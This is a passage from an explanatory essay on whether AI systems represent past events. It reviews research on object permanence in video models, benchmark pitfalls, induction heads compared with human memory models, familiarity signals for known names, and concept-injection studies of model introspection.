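Xie and Alanwar compared V-JEPA 2 with a simple baseline that repeats the encoder's activations from the last visible moment while the strip is hidden. With a stationary ball, this copy counts as "present" in 97–98% of scenes on average. A high score with a stationary ball would therefore not show that a network represents anything hidden, because repeating old activations is enough to pass the test.

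Copying the last view works for a while even when the ball is moving. It gave "present" in every scene after 0.27 seconds and in 58% after 1.07 seconds, but in only 8% after 2.93 seconds. The ball moves 24 pixels a second and the largest ball is 64 pixels wide, so the old view of a large ball still partly covers the right place for the first second or two. A short success with a moving ball is therefore also weak evidence. V-JEPA 2 scored well below the copy in both cases, and it mostly replaced the ball with background instead of keeping its last view of it.

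The baseline helps in judging a predictor that Xie and Alanwar trained further on 59,000 clips of people and robots handling objects. In many clips, they hid a region from some point until the end, as if something had moved in front of an object. After this training, ViT-H retained a stationary ball until the end of the test and a moving one for 1.1 seconds.

This no longer looks like object permanence once the prediction is also compared with a third version of the scene, in which the ball stops where it was last visible. After 0.8 seconds, the prediction was closest to the stopped ball in 77% of scenes and to the moving ball in 18%, because the predictor had learned to leave a hidden object where it was.

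Still, this predictor does more than copy the last view. When the last frames showed that the strip was empty, the share of "present" at 0.8 seconds fell from 63% to 5%, whereas a copy would have stayed the same. A person who wrongly thinks that a ball has stopped behind a screen still has a belief about the ball, and gives it up on finding nothing there. The retrained predictor's output resembles such a belief because it is wrong about where the ball is and changes when the strip is shown to be empty. One can therefore reasonably argue that the predictor represents the ball but misrepresents its position.

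Other training had nearly the opposite effect. Xie and Alanwar continued to train the smaller ViT-L on internet-style clips, with regions hidden throughout each clip as in Meta's original training. After 0.8 seconds its prediction was closest to the moving ball in 72% of scenes, so it usually predicted the ball's continued motion. But after about a second it kept a stationary ball in only 15%. We would expect a person who can follow a hidden moving ball to know that a motionless one is still there. These networks can have one ability without the other, so "object permanence" may be a misleading name for either.

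### VideoMAE and Cosmos

V-JEPA 2's failure might be due to its predicting activations, so Xie and Alanwar also tested two networks that work differently. One of them, VideoMAE, fills in missing pixels. Its large version reproduced the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and smaller ones hardly at all. At first, when the ball was plain, VideoMAE falsely appeared to remember balls that had never been in its input. Because a plain surface has no variation in brightness, the way VideoMAE scales its pixels made almost any prediction look like a match. Giving the ball a checked pattern solved the problem.

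NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B turns video into a sequence of codes and predicts later codes from earlier ones, much as a language model continues a text. Xie and Alanwar showed it a ball going into a box. They then measured how much more probable the model made the codes for a ball than those for an empty box when the box opened. They subtracted the same measurement for a control scene to find out what difference the hidden ball had made.

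Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in both moving and stationary boxes when the control was a box that had never contained one. But Xie and Alanwar also used a second control, in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed. Compared with this control, Cosmos still favoured the ball in a stationary box, in 97% of 30 scenes after about one second and 87% after two. In a moving box the advantage disappeared, and Cosmos favoured the ball in only 53% and 23% of scenes at those times.

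Cosmos therefore succeeded earlier with the moving box because its input had included a ball somewhere in the scene, not because it represented the ball as being in the box. A network can respond to a ball having been present without tracking where the ball is now. The control in which a ball leaves the picture can distinguish these two abilities, whereas a control without any ball cannot.

### Why a better benchmark score is not enough

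Xie and Alanwar next trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Afterwards, the predictor predicted the ball in every scene where it had gone in, for stationary and moving boxes and for delays of up to 2.93 seconds, and almost never when it had not. This success is not surprising in scenes from the same rendering program as the training scenes, but the predictor also predicted the ball in 85–97% of scenes with backgrounds from natural video.

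The training also raised the network's score on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark that applies the violation-of-expectation method to machines. The benchmark pairs each possible video with an impossible one, and the network is right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. ViT-H's score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. One possible explanation is that the network had learned object permanence and the benchmark detected it.

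To check this, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on similar scenes in which it never had to fill in the inside of a reopened box. In one version objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in every frame. IntPhys scores can be calculated in different ways, so the table gives one result with two frames of context and another using each video's lowest error across several context lengths.

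| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | at most 17% |
| Boxes that close and reopen | 93.3% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Normal motion | 94.3% | 93.3% | at most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | at most 30% |
| Random jumps | 88.7% | 91.0% | at most 30% |

Training with normal motion raised the score at least as much as training with boxes, though it did not teach the predictor to keep a ball in a box. With two frames of context, training with random jumps produced nearly half the gain, although no object in those scenes stayed in the same place from one frame to the next. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something else, perhaps practice with rendered scenes. The scores also don't reflect how well the predictor follows a moving ball. After about a second, it kept the ball in 88%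 of scenes after training with normal motion, 58% after training with random jumps and 18% after training without motion. Yet with two frames of context, the benchmark ranks training without motion above training with random jumps.

A network can also improve on the belief probe while getting worse on the benchmark, as happened with the edited films of a coin in a hand. A predictor that had not trained on the version in which the coin vanishes early always expected the coin in that version, because it had learned that a hand that once held a coin still holds it. Xie and Alanwar then trained the encoder as well, using all three versions and some scenes with boxes. The network now expected a coin only when one was still in the hand, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance. The coin result rests on eight held-out events, only three of which included the early disappearance,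 so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a more basic problem with using prediction error as a measure of surprise. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole, and in each case the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or fell past it. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling past only with the hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger for stopping in both cases. The model therefore seemed to detect the impossible event with the hole, but with the platform its error was larger for the normal event.

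If Hristov and colleagues had tested V-JEPA 2 only with the hole, they could have concluded that it predicts unsupported objects will fall. Baillargeon's control infants helped rule out a similar concern about the rotating screen experiment, but V-JEPA 2 fails the equivalent check. Xie and Alanwar found that in films of magic tricks, V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of motion rather than the moments viewers rated as surprising.

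Adding up errors over a whole video causes further confusion, because errors elsewhere in the picture may hide a network's response to the impossible event or be mistaken for a response when there was none. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures error only at the place and time of the impossible event, and finds that this local score often needs to be reported beside the overall one because the two can disagree.

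Reported scores on such tests continue to rise. *Time-JEPA* (2026) adds measurements of physical quantities over time to the training of the original V-JEPA. The resulting model scored 70.1% on 384 pairs of videos that test object permanence, compared with 56.5% for the original. But further training on video alone raised the score to 65.9%, so the measurements account for less than a third of the gain. The test again uses prediction error over the whole video, so even that third may not come from how the model handles hidden objects.

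The belief probe has limits too. Nearly all of Xie and Alanwar's results come from one rendering program, with one speed, one path and rigid boxes, and they have not yet tested paired versions of a scene in real footage of objects passing behind things. They also did not test the later V-JEPA 2.1 or the version that plans a robot's actions. ViT-H scores only 70% on IntPhys with their lowest-error method, far below the published results for V-JEPA models, so how much the scoring method matters may partly depend on their software. Their results are strong evidence that an IntPhys score can rise without object permanence, but weaker evidence about what video networks in general can do.

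### Networks that generate the return

Some networks generate complete videos, so researchers can hide an object and see what the network generates when the object should reappear. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 clips in which the camera turns away from something that is changing, such as pouring powder, and then turns back. A copy of the last view would be wrong, because the powder keeps pouring while it is out of view.

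They tested ten models. Their main measure uses a separate program to look for the object in each frame after the camera returns. The score is the share of those frames in which the program finds the object, multiplied by its average confidence. If it finds the object in 30 of 40 frames with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.6. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58.

LTX-Video came third with 0.33, mainly because it hardly moved the camera. The object never left the picture, so the program kept detecting it. LTX-Video also had the highest score on questions about continuity of memory, which another AI model answered by watching the videos. A model can pass a memory test without memory by keeping the camera still, just as it can by copying the last view. Chen and colleagues noticed the problem because they also measured whether the camera moved as instructed.

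The main score measures only whether an object of the right kind has reappeared. A cup counts even if it is a different cup, or if its fill level should have changed while the camera was turned away but did not. *World Observer* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this sort use an AI model to rate whether the return looks natural, rather than checking where the object actually went. This criticism is a little unfair to Chen and colleagues, who also compared the generated videos with the real ones pixel by pixel. But pixels can differ for many reasons besides a mistake about the hidden object.

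In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the ability directly. They wrote 150 programs that generate scenes with hidden, falling and colliding objects, and used 1.5 million of these scenes to train a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano. Twenty people then compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. The trained model came third overall and first, by a wide margin, among the four models that continue a video from its last frame.

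One scene tests containment well. Three identical cups, with a ball under the front one, stand on a turntable that makes half a turn. The trained model lifted the cup now at the back and revealed the ball. Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, turned the table correctly but revealed the ball under the cup now at the front, where the ball had started. It had kept the ball's old position but lost the ball's connection to its cup, much as Cosmos-Predict1 failed to keep a ball in a moving box.

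The ranking is less informative about object permanence than these examples, because the people who compared the videos also judged how natural the motion looked and how well it fitted the written description. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes, so the model may have learned how those programs work, as ViT-H may have done with its boxes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole gap. The most useful comparison would have been with Cosmos3-Nano without the extra training, but it was not among the 14 models.

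*iSEE* (2026) belongs to a line of work on networks that assign each object its own group of activations, called a slot. It follows an object out of sight and back, and checks whether the same slot holds the object before and after. This tests whether the network represents the returning object as the same object, which can't be tested with a detector that looks for any cup. But a slot could hold a ball throughout without the network treating the ball's reappearance any differently from its first appearance. To show a functional sense of re-occurrence, researchers would have to find a signal that distinguishes the two and that the network uses.

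## Language models and text that has occurred before

Researchers can look for a signal that distinguishes a second appearance from a first more easily in a language model than in a video network. They can repeat text exactly, and they have partly worked out how a model responds to the repetition. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token.

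### Weights and stored activations

Earlier text can affect a prediction through the weights, which training adjusted to make the training text more probable, and through the keys and values the model has stored for earlier positions in the current text.

Training resembles the wearing of James's gutter, in that each passage changes the weights a little and so changes how the model processes later text. A sentence that occurs a thousand times in training becomes easy for the model to continue, but the weights don't contain a separate entry for each occurrence. Many passages change the same weights, so the weights have the same drawback as the overlapping traces that Robins described.

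A language model stores separate activations for each position in the current text, in order, like entries in a ship's log. Processing the text doesn't change the weights, so if the software deletes these activations at the end of a conversation, the model is exactly as it was before.

After "to be or not to", a language model may predict "be" because the phrase was common in its training or because it appeared a page earlier in the same text. Researchers separate these two influences by using tokens in random order, since training gives the model no reason to expect one random order over another.

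### From A B C D A B to C

Suppose a text consists of four random tokens followed by the first two again, as in A B C D A B. The weights alone give no reason to expect C next. Transformers, the standard design for language models, can still predict it, largely because of attention heads called induction heads. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

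*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a pair of heads in successive layers can do this. In both, each position starts with numbers that encode its token and its place in the text.

One way begins with a previous-token head. At every position, this head finds the position just before and copies its token. The activations then contain the following:

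| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Copied from the position before | – | A | B | C | D | A |

In the next layer, the induction head at position 6 uses its own token, B, as the query and compares it with the copied tokens. Only position 3 has a copied B. The head adds C, the token at position 3, to the activations at position 6, which makes C more probable as the next token. Researchers call this K-composition because the previous-token head's output serves as the key.

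The other way begins with a duplicate-token head. At position 6, this head uses B as the query, compares it with the earlier tokens themselves and finds B at position 2. It copies the position, not the token, so the activations at position 6 include "2". In the next layer, the induction head uses that position as its query, finds the position just after it, and takes the token there, which is again C. Researchers call this Q-composition because the duplicate-token head's output serves as the query.

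A previous-token head operates when the model first processes a text, whether or not anything repeats, while a duplicate-token head has no information to pass on until a token recurs. Both descriptions come from very small models with little more than two attention layers. Ji-An and colleagues expect individual heads in large models to behave in more complicated ways.

### Is this a sense of re-occurrence?

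With a previous-token head, the activations at position 6 receive C but no record that B has occurred before. The repetition still affects where the induction head attends. Ji-An and colleagues found that one such head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gave most of its attention to the start of the text until the tokens began to repeat, and then switched to the token that had followed the current one the first time. But the head mainly passes on which token came next.

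A duplicate-token head marks each repeated token with the position of its earlier occurrence, and the induction head then uses that position. This meets the definition of a functional sense of re-occurrence, in the same modest way as the email program that files duplicates.

The mark can also be wrong. If researchers changed the stored 2 to a 3, the simple circuit would predict D, as it would if B had occurred at position 3. We can call this an error about the earlier text if the head's function is to find earlier occurrences. Arguably it is, because training preserves such heads when correct positions improve prediction. But a prediction can fail without any error about the past. If the text continues as A B C D A B E, the model's prediction of C was wrong, although the duplicate-token head correctly marked B's earlier occurrence at position 2.

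It is less clear that the position marks the earlier B as *past*. It may only record where that B is. A head in this kind of model can read only from the current position and those before it, so any other occurrence it finds must be earlier, and the circuit never has to distinguish an earlier occurrence from one that is merely elsewhere. The circuit does use the order of positions, since it needs the token just after B and not the one just before. The duplicate-token head therefore marks a repetition, but the design of the network, not the signal, ensures that the other occurrence came first.

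### A model of human recall

Ji-An and colleagues compared induction heads with the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, an influential account of human memory. Psychologists use it to explain experiments in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

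CMR represents the recent past by a list of numbers called the temporal context, which changes with every word:

t_i = ρ t_(i−1) + β t_i^IN

Here t_i is the context after word i, t_(i−1) is the context just before that word, and t_i^IN is the context that the word itself brings in. β sets how much the new word changes the context, and ρ sets how much of the old context remains, with a value that keeps the length of t_i at 1. During study, t_i^IN depends only on associations the word already had. During recall, it can also include the context in which the word occurred on the list, in a proportion set by γ. The model learns associations in both directions between each word and the context just before it.

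Suppose someone studies the words A, B, C and D, that each word at first adds only itself to the context, and that β is 0.6. Then ρ is 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. When C appears, the context contains B with a strength of 0.6 and A at 0.48. When D appears, it contains C at 0.6, B at 0.48 and A at 0.38. If B now returns and again adds only itself, it matches the context stored with C at 0.6 and the one stored with D at 0.48. It doesn't match the context stored with A, because B had not yet occurred then, so recall tends to run forwards.

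B may also bring back the context in which it first occurred. That context is one step from both A's and C's, so its similarity to each is 0.8. Combining B with its old context favours the words on both sides of B, the later one more strongly, as psychologists find in people.

In Ji-An and colleagues' comparison, a word corresponds to a token and its temporal context to a position. The associations from words to contexts function like a duplicate-token head, since they use the present word to retrieve where it occurred earlier. The associations from contexts to words function like an induction head. The main difference is that a transformer gives each token its position directly, whereas CMR computes each context from the previous one.

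They then fitted CMR to the attention of heads in 12 language models with between a few tens of millions and eight billion weights. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with as many adjustable numbers. This is a good fit, but CMR can take many shapes. For example, when β is 1 and γ is 0, it recalls a list in strict order without skipping anything, which people seldom do. The values of β that fitted the heads best were close to those that fit human recall, which is more telling than the good fit.

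Ji-An and colleagues also switched off the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, this advantage shrank more than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. They warn that other heads may compensate for those switched off, and that the CMR-like heads might help prediction for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

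### How much of the surroundings comes back

Later experiments found less of the human pattern. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained models of the GPT-2 design and gave them 500 tokens in random order, followed by the same sequence again. They measured how far the induction heads' attention spread around the earlier occurrence of each token. It declined gradually over the tokens that followed, but they saw no such decline over the tokens before. For most heads, the decline fitted the curve

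a e^(−t/τ)

where t is the distance in tokens, a is the height of the curve and τ is between 2 and 4. If τ is 3, the extra attention falls to 37% of its starting value after three tokens and to less than 4% after ten. In people, the tendency to recall neighbouring items extends over a wide range of timescales, and Mistry and colleagues found no evidence of anything so broad in transformers. When they switched off about 5% of the heads, chosen for their high induction scores, the models' predictions no longer favoured neighbouring tokens.

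In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with seven to nine billion weights. They presented 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and averaged the models' predictions over 5,000 orders to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings. People would be more likely to recall several words on either side of the repeated word. The versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma trained to follow instructions instead favoured the one word that had followed it in the list, while Llama hardly favoured that word.

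Even a clear preference was small in absolute terms. The highest average probability for the next word was about 7%, in the basic version of Gemma. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen, the average was 0.02% after Bajaj and colleagues switched off 100 induction heads and 0.6% after they switched off 100 other heads. Switching off other heads often strengthened the preference, possibly because some of them normally weaken it.

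These results differ from Ji-An's partly because of method, since a head's attention can spread over several tokens while the prediction favours only one. But the difference still weakens the claim that transformers remember as people do. An induction head is useful because it finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence, which doesn't require retrieving much of the surrounding context.

### Tasks that ask about the earlier text

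When a language model reads A B C D A B and predicts C, the prediction is about what comes next, not about the earlier text. This resembles priming, in which the past influences a response that is about something else. To find out whether a model can be wrong about the earlier text, researchers have to give it a task in which that text determines the right answer.

In the same 2026 paper, Bajaj and colleagues gave models a prompt with several lists of 14 letters, each followed by its copy, and then a new list to copy. The instruction-trained Llama gave the correct next letter a probability of 0.98, although it had hardly favoured the next word in the random lists. A model's use of earlier text when no task requires it is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. Switching off 50 induction heads reduced Llama's probability to 0.28, while switching off 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.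 The contrast disappears with more heads, since switching off 100 random ones reduced Qwen's probability to zero. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably.

When Llama copies a list wrongly, its error is about that list and can be traced to the attention heads that read from it. By the conditions of information, use and error, the model represents the earlier list. It need not represent the list as earlier, because the task is the same as copying a list still in view.

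A model can copy earlier text without telling one occasion from another. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make this distinction. They used five short "episodes" that shared a middle token, such as B A H, C A F and X A M, separated by 200 random tokens. The text ended with the first two tokens of one episode. After X A, for example, the right answer was M. An induction head that matched only the last token would match A in all five episodes and could not single out the right one.

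Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma usually assigned the highest probability to the right token, though tokens from the other episodes also became somewhat more likely. Switching off induction heads spread the probability more evenly over the five episodes, and switching off 50 or 100 random heads sometimes had a similar effect. The paper's abstract says the middle episodes were hardest, but its account of the results says several models did worse on earlier episodes and best on those near the end.

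Bajaj and colleagues also tested models without attention, including Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size state and updates it at each token, somewhat as CMR updates its context. Mamba also favoured the token that had followed an earlier occurrence, but it retrieved the right episode less reliably than the transformers did. So this kind of prediction doesn't require a separate record of every position, though such a record seems to help when several episodes are alike.

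A more direct method is to ask whether something has occurred before. In an experiment that *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, models first studied a list of facts and then judged test facts "old" or "new". The new facts were recombinations of old ones. If the list placed a lawyer in a park and a doctor in a bank, for instance, a new fact might place the lawyer in the bank. Both parts would then be familiar, so the model would need to have kept track of which had occurred together. The strength of its answer is

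a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

where q is the test fact, and a value above zero favours "old". If the model gives "old" a probability of 0.8 and "new" 0.2, a is about 1.4. An "old" judgement can be wrong about the list, but as with people's "know" judgements, the question supplies part of the reference to the past.

### Setting, position and date

The episodes in *Beyond Semantics* are the closest parallel to what James called the setting. The token A alone could belong to any of the five episodes, and the X that came with it identifies which one, much as the thought of the Academy identified the occasion on which James had seen the painting. The parallel is more general in CMR, where a word brings back the context in which it occurred, and that context brings back other things from the same time.

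Position 2 is related only to the other positions in the same text, so it doesn't indicate when the text arrived, or whether a person typed it or the model produced it. James, by contrast, located his visit to Florence by its relation to other things he already thought of as past, such as the years since. A model can use dates and names that appear in the text, but it can use the dates in a history book the same way. Nothing in the circuit for finding C corresponds to James's requirement that the remembered event belong to one's own past.

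Stored activations also never go away, whereas James required that a remembered event have been out of mind in the meantime. The keys and values for position 2 remain unchanged when the model reaches position 6, much as the clock's strokes had never left the mind of Exner's absorbed worker. This objection isn't decisive, because being available differs from being in mind. Most stored positions have almost no effect on a given prediction, just as James's paths have none until something excites them.

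The causal theory of memory is more favourable, because stored keys and values are the kind of lasting state that Martin and Deutscher required. If a user returns to a conversation after a week, however, the software may have deleted the keys and values and have to recompute them from the saved text. The model is then like Kent, who learned about his own accident from Gray's report. The new activations may be practically identical to the old ones, but a causal theorist would have to say that the model remembered before the break and has only relearned since. Few people would expect whether a model remembers to depend on how a company manages its storage, which suggests that the distinction between remembering and relearning matters less for these systems than for humans.

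Some programs keep earlier conversations outside the model and search them when needed. The one in *Evoking User Memory* (2026) is based on psychologists' distinction between familiarity and recollection. It compares the user's request with each stored entry. If the best matches are similar enough, or the uncertainty about them is low enough, it treats the request as familiar and retrieves the closest entries. Otherwise it uses a slower process that involves more reasoning. The earlier text has been out of use until then, and an explicit familiarity signal determines which process the program uses. But the signal measures similarity, so a user's first question about a topic could trigger it if the stored entries cover a similar one.

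### Signals that a name is known

A language model's weights contain no log of the training text, so any sign that something appeared in that text has to come from how the model processes that thing now. James and Maudsley discussed the same possibility for nerves that respond more easily after use. The best evidence for such a sign in language models comes from names.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few components from a large set. For each component, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones.

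A few components separated known from unknown names well for all four kinds of name. One component, for known names, was active on "Michael Jordan", and another, for unknown names, was active on "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". The signals were strongest in the middle layers. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the component for unknown names was active more often and the one for known names less often.

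To find out whether the model uses these signals, Ferrando and colleagues added one of them to its activations as it processed a question:

x_new = x + α d

Here x stands for the original activations, d for the direction that corresponds to the component, and α for the amount added. Adding the signal for unknown names made the smaller model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions, and also a question about a famous player. Adding the signal for known names made it invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The signal for unknown names also reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

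The signals therefore carry information, affect what the model does and can cause it to make mistakes, but it is less clear what they stand for. A signal for "known" might mean that the name appeared in training, that it is common, or that the model can now answer questions about it. Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names by the answers the models gave, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

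*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides evidence against two of the three. Brzezinka gave four Polish models well-known names, obscure but real ones, and invented ones, 42 of each in four categories. Even in the smallest model, a probe could distinguish well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly before the model began to answer. It also separated well-known names from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't simply reflect odd spelling in the invented names. Some of the obscure names had probably occurred in training. If so, the signal doesn't track whether a name has ever occurred.

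The signal also does not reliably indicate that the model can answer. It was nearly perfect in all four models, but by a strict standard, which required a correct answer every time, they succeeded on only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 well-known athletes, in order of model size. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The models also almost never used the signal to hold back. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer in 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones.

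The remaining factor is how often the name appeared in the model's training text. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a larger study, used 1,200 real Polish names, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In the largest Bielik model, the rank correlation between the signal and page views was 0.57. It was about 0.1 in two models of similar size without special training in Polish, though they also distinguished real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair of otherwise matched models and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

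Page views are only a stand-in for how often a name occurs in training text, but the comparison of matched models is good evidence that exposure itself changes the signal. The same paper confirms that a model can use this signal. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the 12 models that declined to answer some questions without special prompting. Shifting its activations one way along the familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way reduced refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

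These signals resemble the feeling of the bus passenger who is sure he has seen a man before but can't think where, except that they track how common a name is rather than whether there was an earlier meeting. A count of earlier occasions can also stand for a present condition, as the ratchet on the governor might stand for wear. When developers train a model to decline questions it can't answer, they give the familiarity signal the new function of indicating what the model can do now. The case that the signal represents the limits of the model's knowledge is then stronger than the case that it represents the model's past.

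### When the model learned something

If a model's weights preserve how often a name appeared in training, they may also preserve when it appeared. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested this with a small Llama model. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up one so that the model could not use what it had already learned about them, and divided the people into six groups. They then trained the model on one group after another, in an order they controlled.

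Afterwards they asked the model about the names in a form it had not seen in training, and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction. A probe could tell names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for names the probe had not been trained on. Groups next to each other in training were harder to tell apart, especially the oldest ones.

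The direction seems to reflect how recently the model last trained on a group, since training it again on an old group moved that group to the most recent end. But recency is not the whole explanation, because training longer on one group also moved it in the "recent" direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also went on to train the model 30 times over on all six groups mixed together, so that it had trained on them all equally recently. The probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully account for the effect.

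People may also judge how long ago something happened partly by how fresh the memory seems, so they can misdate an old event they have gone over many times. A model that relied on this direction could make the same mistake, because enough extra training on an old group could make that group look more recent than it was.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use information about the order of its training, but nobody has shown that models rely on this information in ordinary use. They trained a model on two groups of names in turn, then trained it further to say which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of this further training, and its other answers were wrong about its own training. On a view like Dretske's or Shea's, the further training gave the activations the function of indicating the order, which they had previously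 only carried information about. This makes them a better candidate than a familiarity signal for representing something as earlier, though the model learned what the two answers meant from its trainers' examples.

The order is that of the names, not of the particular occasions on which they appeared. In another version of the experiment, every name appeared in both stages of training but with different questions, such as one about a person's birth date in one stage and one about their occupation in the other. Probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and could not do so at all after training on mixed data. A model trained in this way is in some respects like K.C., who could recall facts about a car he used to own but not any occasion when he had driven it.

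## Language models asked about their own earlier states

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about when it had learned a name. Other researchers have asked models about their activations from earlier in the same conversation. The answers alone prove little, because models learn how to describe thoughts from human writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore inserted known patterns into models' activations and compared the models' answers with those patterns.

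### Inserting a concept

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations of one layer just before the answer. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what the requests share and leaves a direction, v, that corresponds to bread. Lindsey inserted the concept by adding a multiple of v to the activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their signals for known and unknown names. If he added too large a multiple, the model produced garbled text.

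Inserting a recorded pattern into a model resembles shining light on labelled memory cells in mice. Both reproduce a state that normally occurs when the model or animal encounters a particular thing. The inserted pattern is therefore a recurrence, but the model has no record of the session in which Lindsey first recorded it. A model that notices the inserted concept is at most noticing that it doesn't belong in the conversation, rather than recognising something it has met before.

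### Does the model notice?

In his first experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could insert "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The answer had to be coherent, report an inserted thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that the model could not infer the insertion from what it had already written.

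Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials when a thought was inserted at the most effective strength and in the most effective layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models reported an inserted thought in 100 trials where nothing was inserted. Insertion didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

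In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, but added that the ocean remained calm. The inserted state affected the output without the model reporting it, much as a studied word helps a volunteer complete a word fragment without feeling familiar. The results also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

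### A disturbance or a concept?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an inserted thought in 4–54% of usable answers but named the right concept in only 1–14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an insertion, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

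Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. In their view, a model often names the right concept only because the insertion keeps pushing its output toward that concept. When they ended the insertion as soon as the question ended, Qwen reported a thought almost as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often if they had inserted it in the later layers.

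This looks like the bus passenger's familiarity without recollection, except that the passenger feels he has met the man before, whereas the model's signal marks a state as out of place. If anything, the signal is closer to a sense of novelty than of recurrence.

Other controls showed that a "yes" can be weak evidence that a model has detected an inserted thought. For many insertion layers, Qwen was as likely to report an inserted thought in another model as in itself. At one layer where it reported its own more often, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless think part of the effect is genuine, because at such layers Qwen reported an inserted thought in itself more often than it gave any of these absurd answers.

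Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether a model can distinguish an inserted concept from an odd prompt. On some trials they inserted nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, on which Lindsey's result had replicated, often reported an inserted thought on these trials too. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They attribute these results to the models responding to anything irregular.

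An earlier result of Lindsey's counts slightly against this. He inserted a concept into a model while it read an unrelated sentence. When he asked what word it was thinking about, the model often named the concept, and when he asked for the sentence, the model could still repeat it word for word. So the models can keep an inserted concept apart from their input, but retrieving each on request is easier than working out which of them made the conversation odd.

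### Removing the concept before the question

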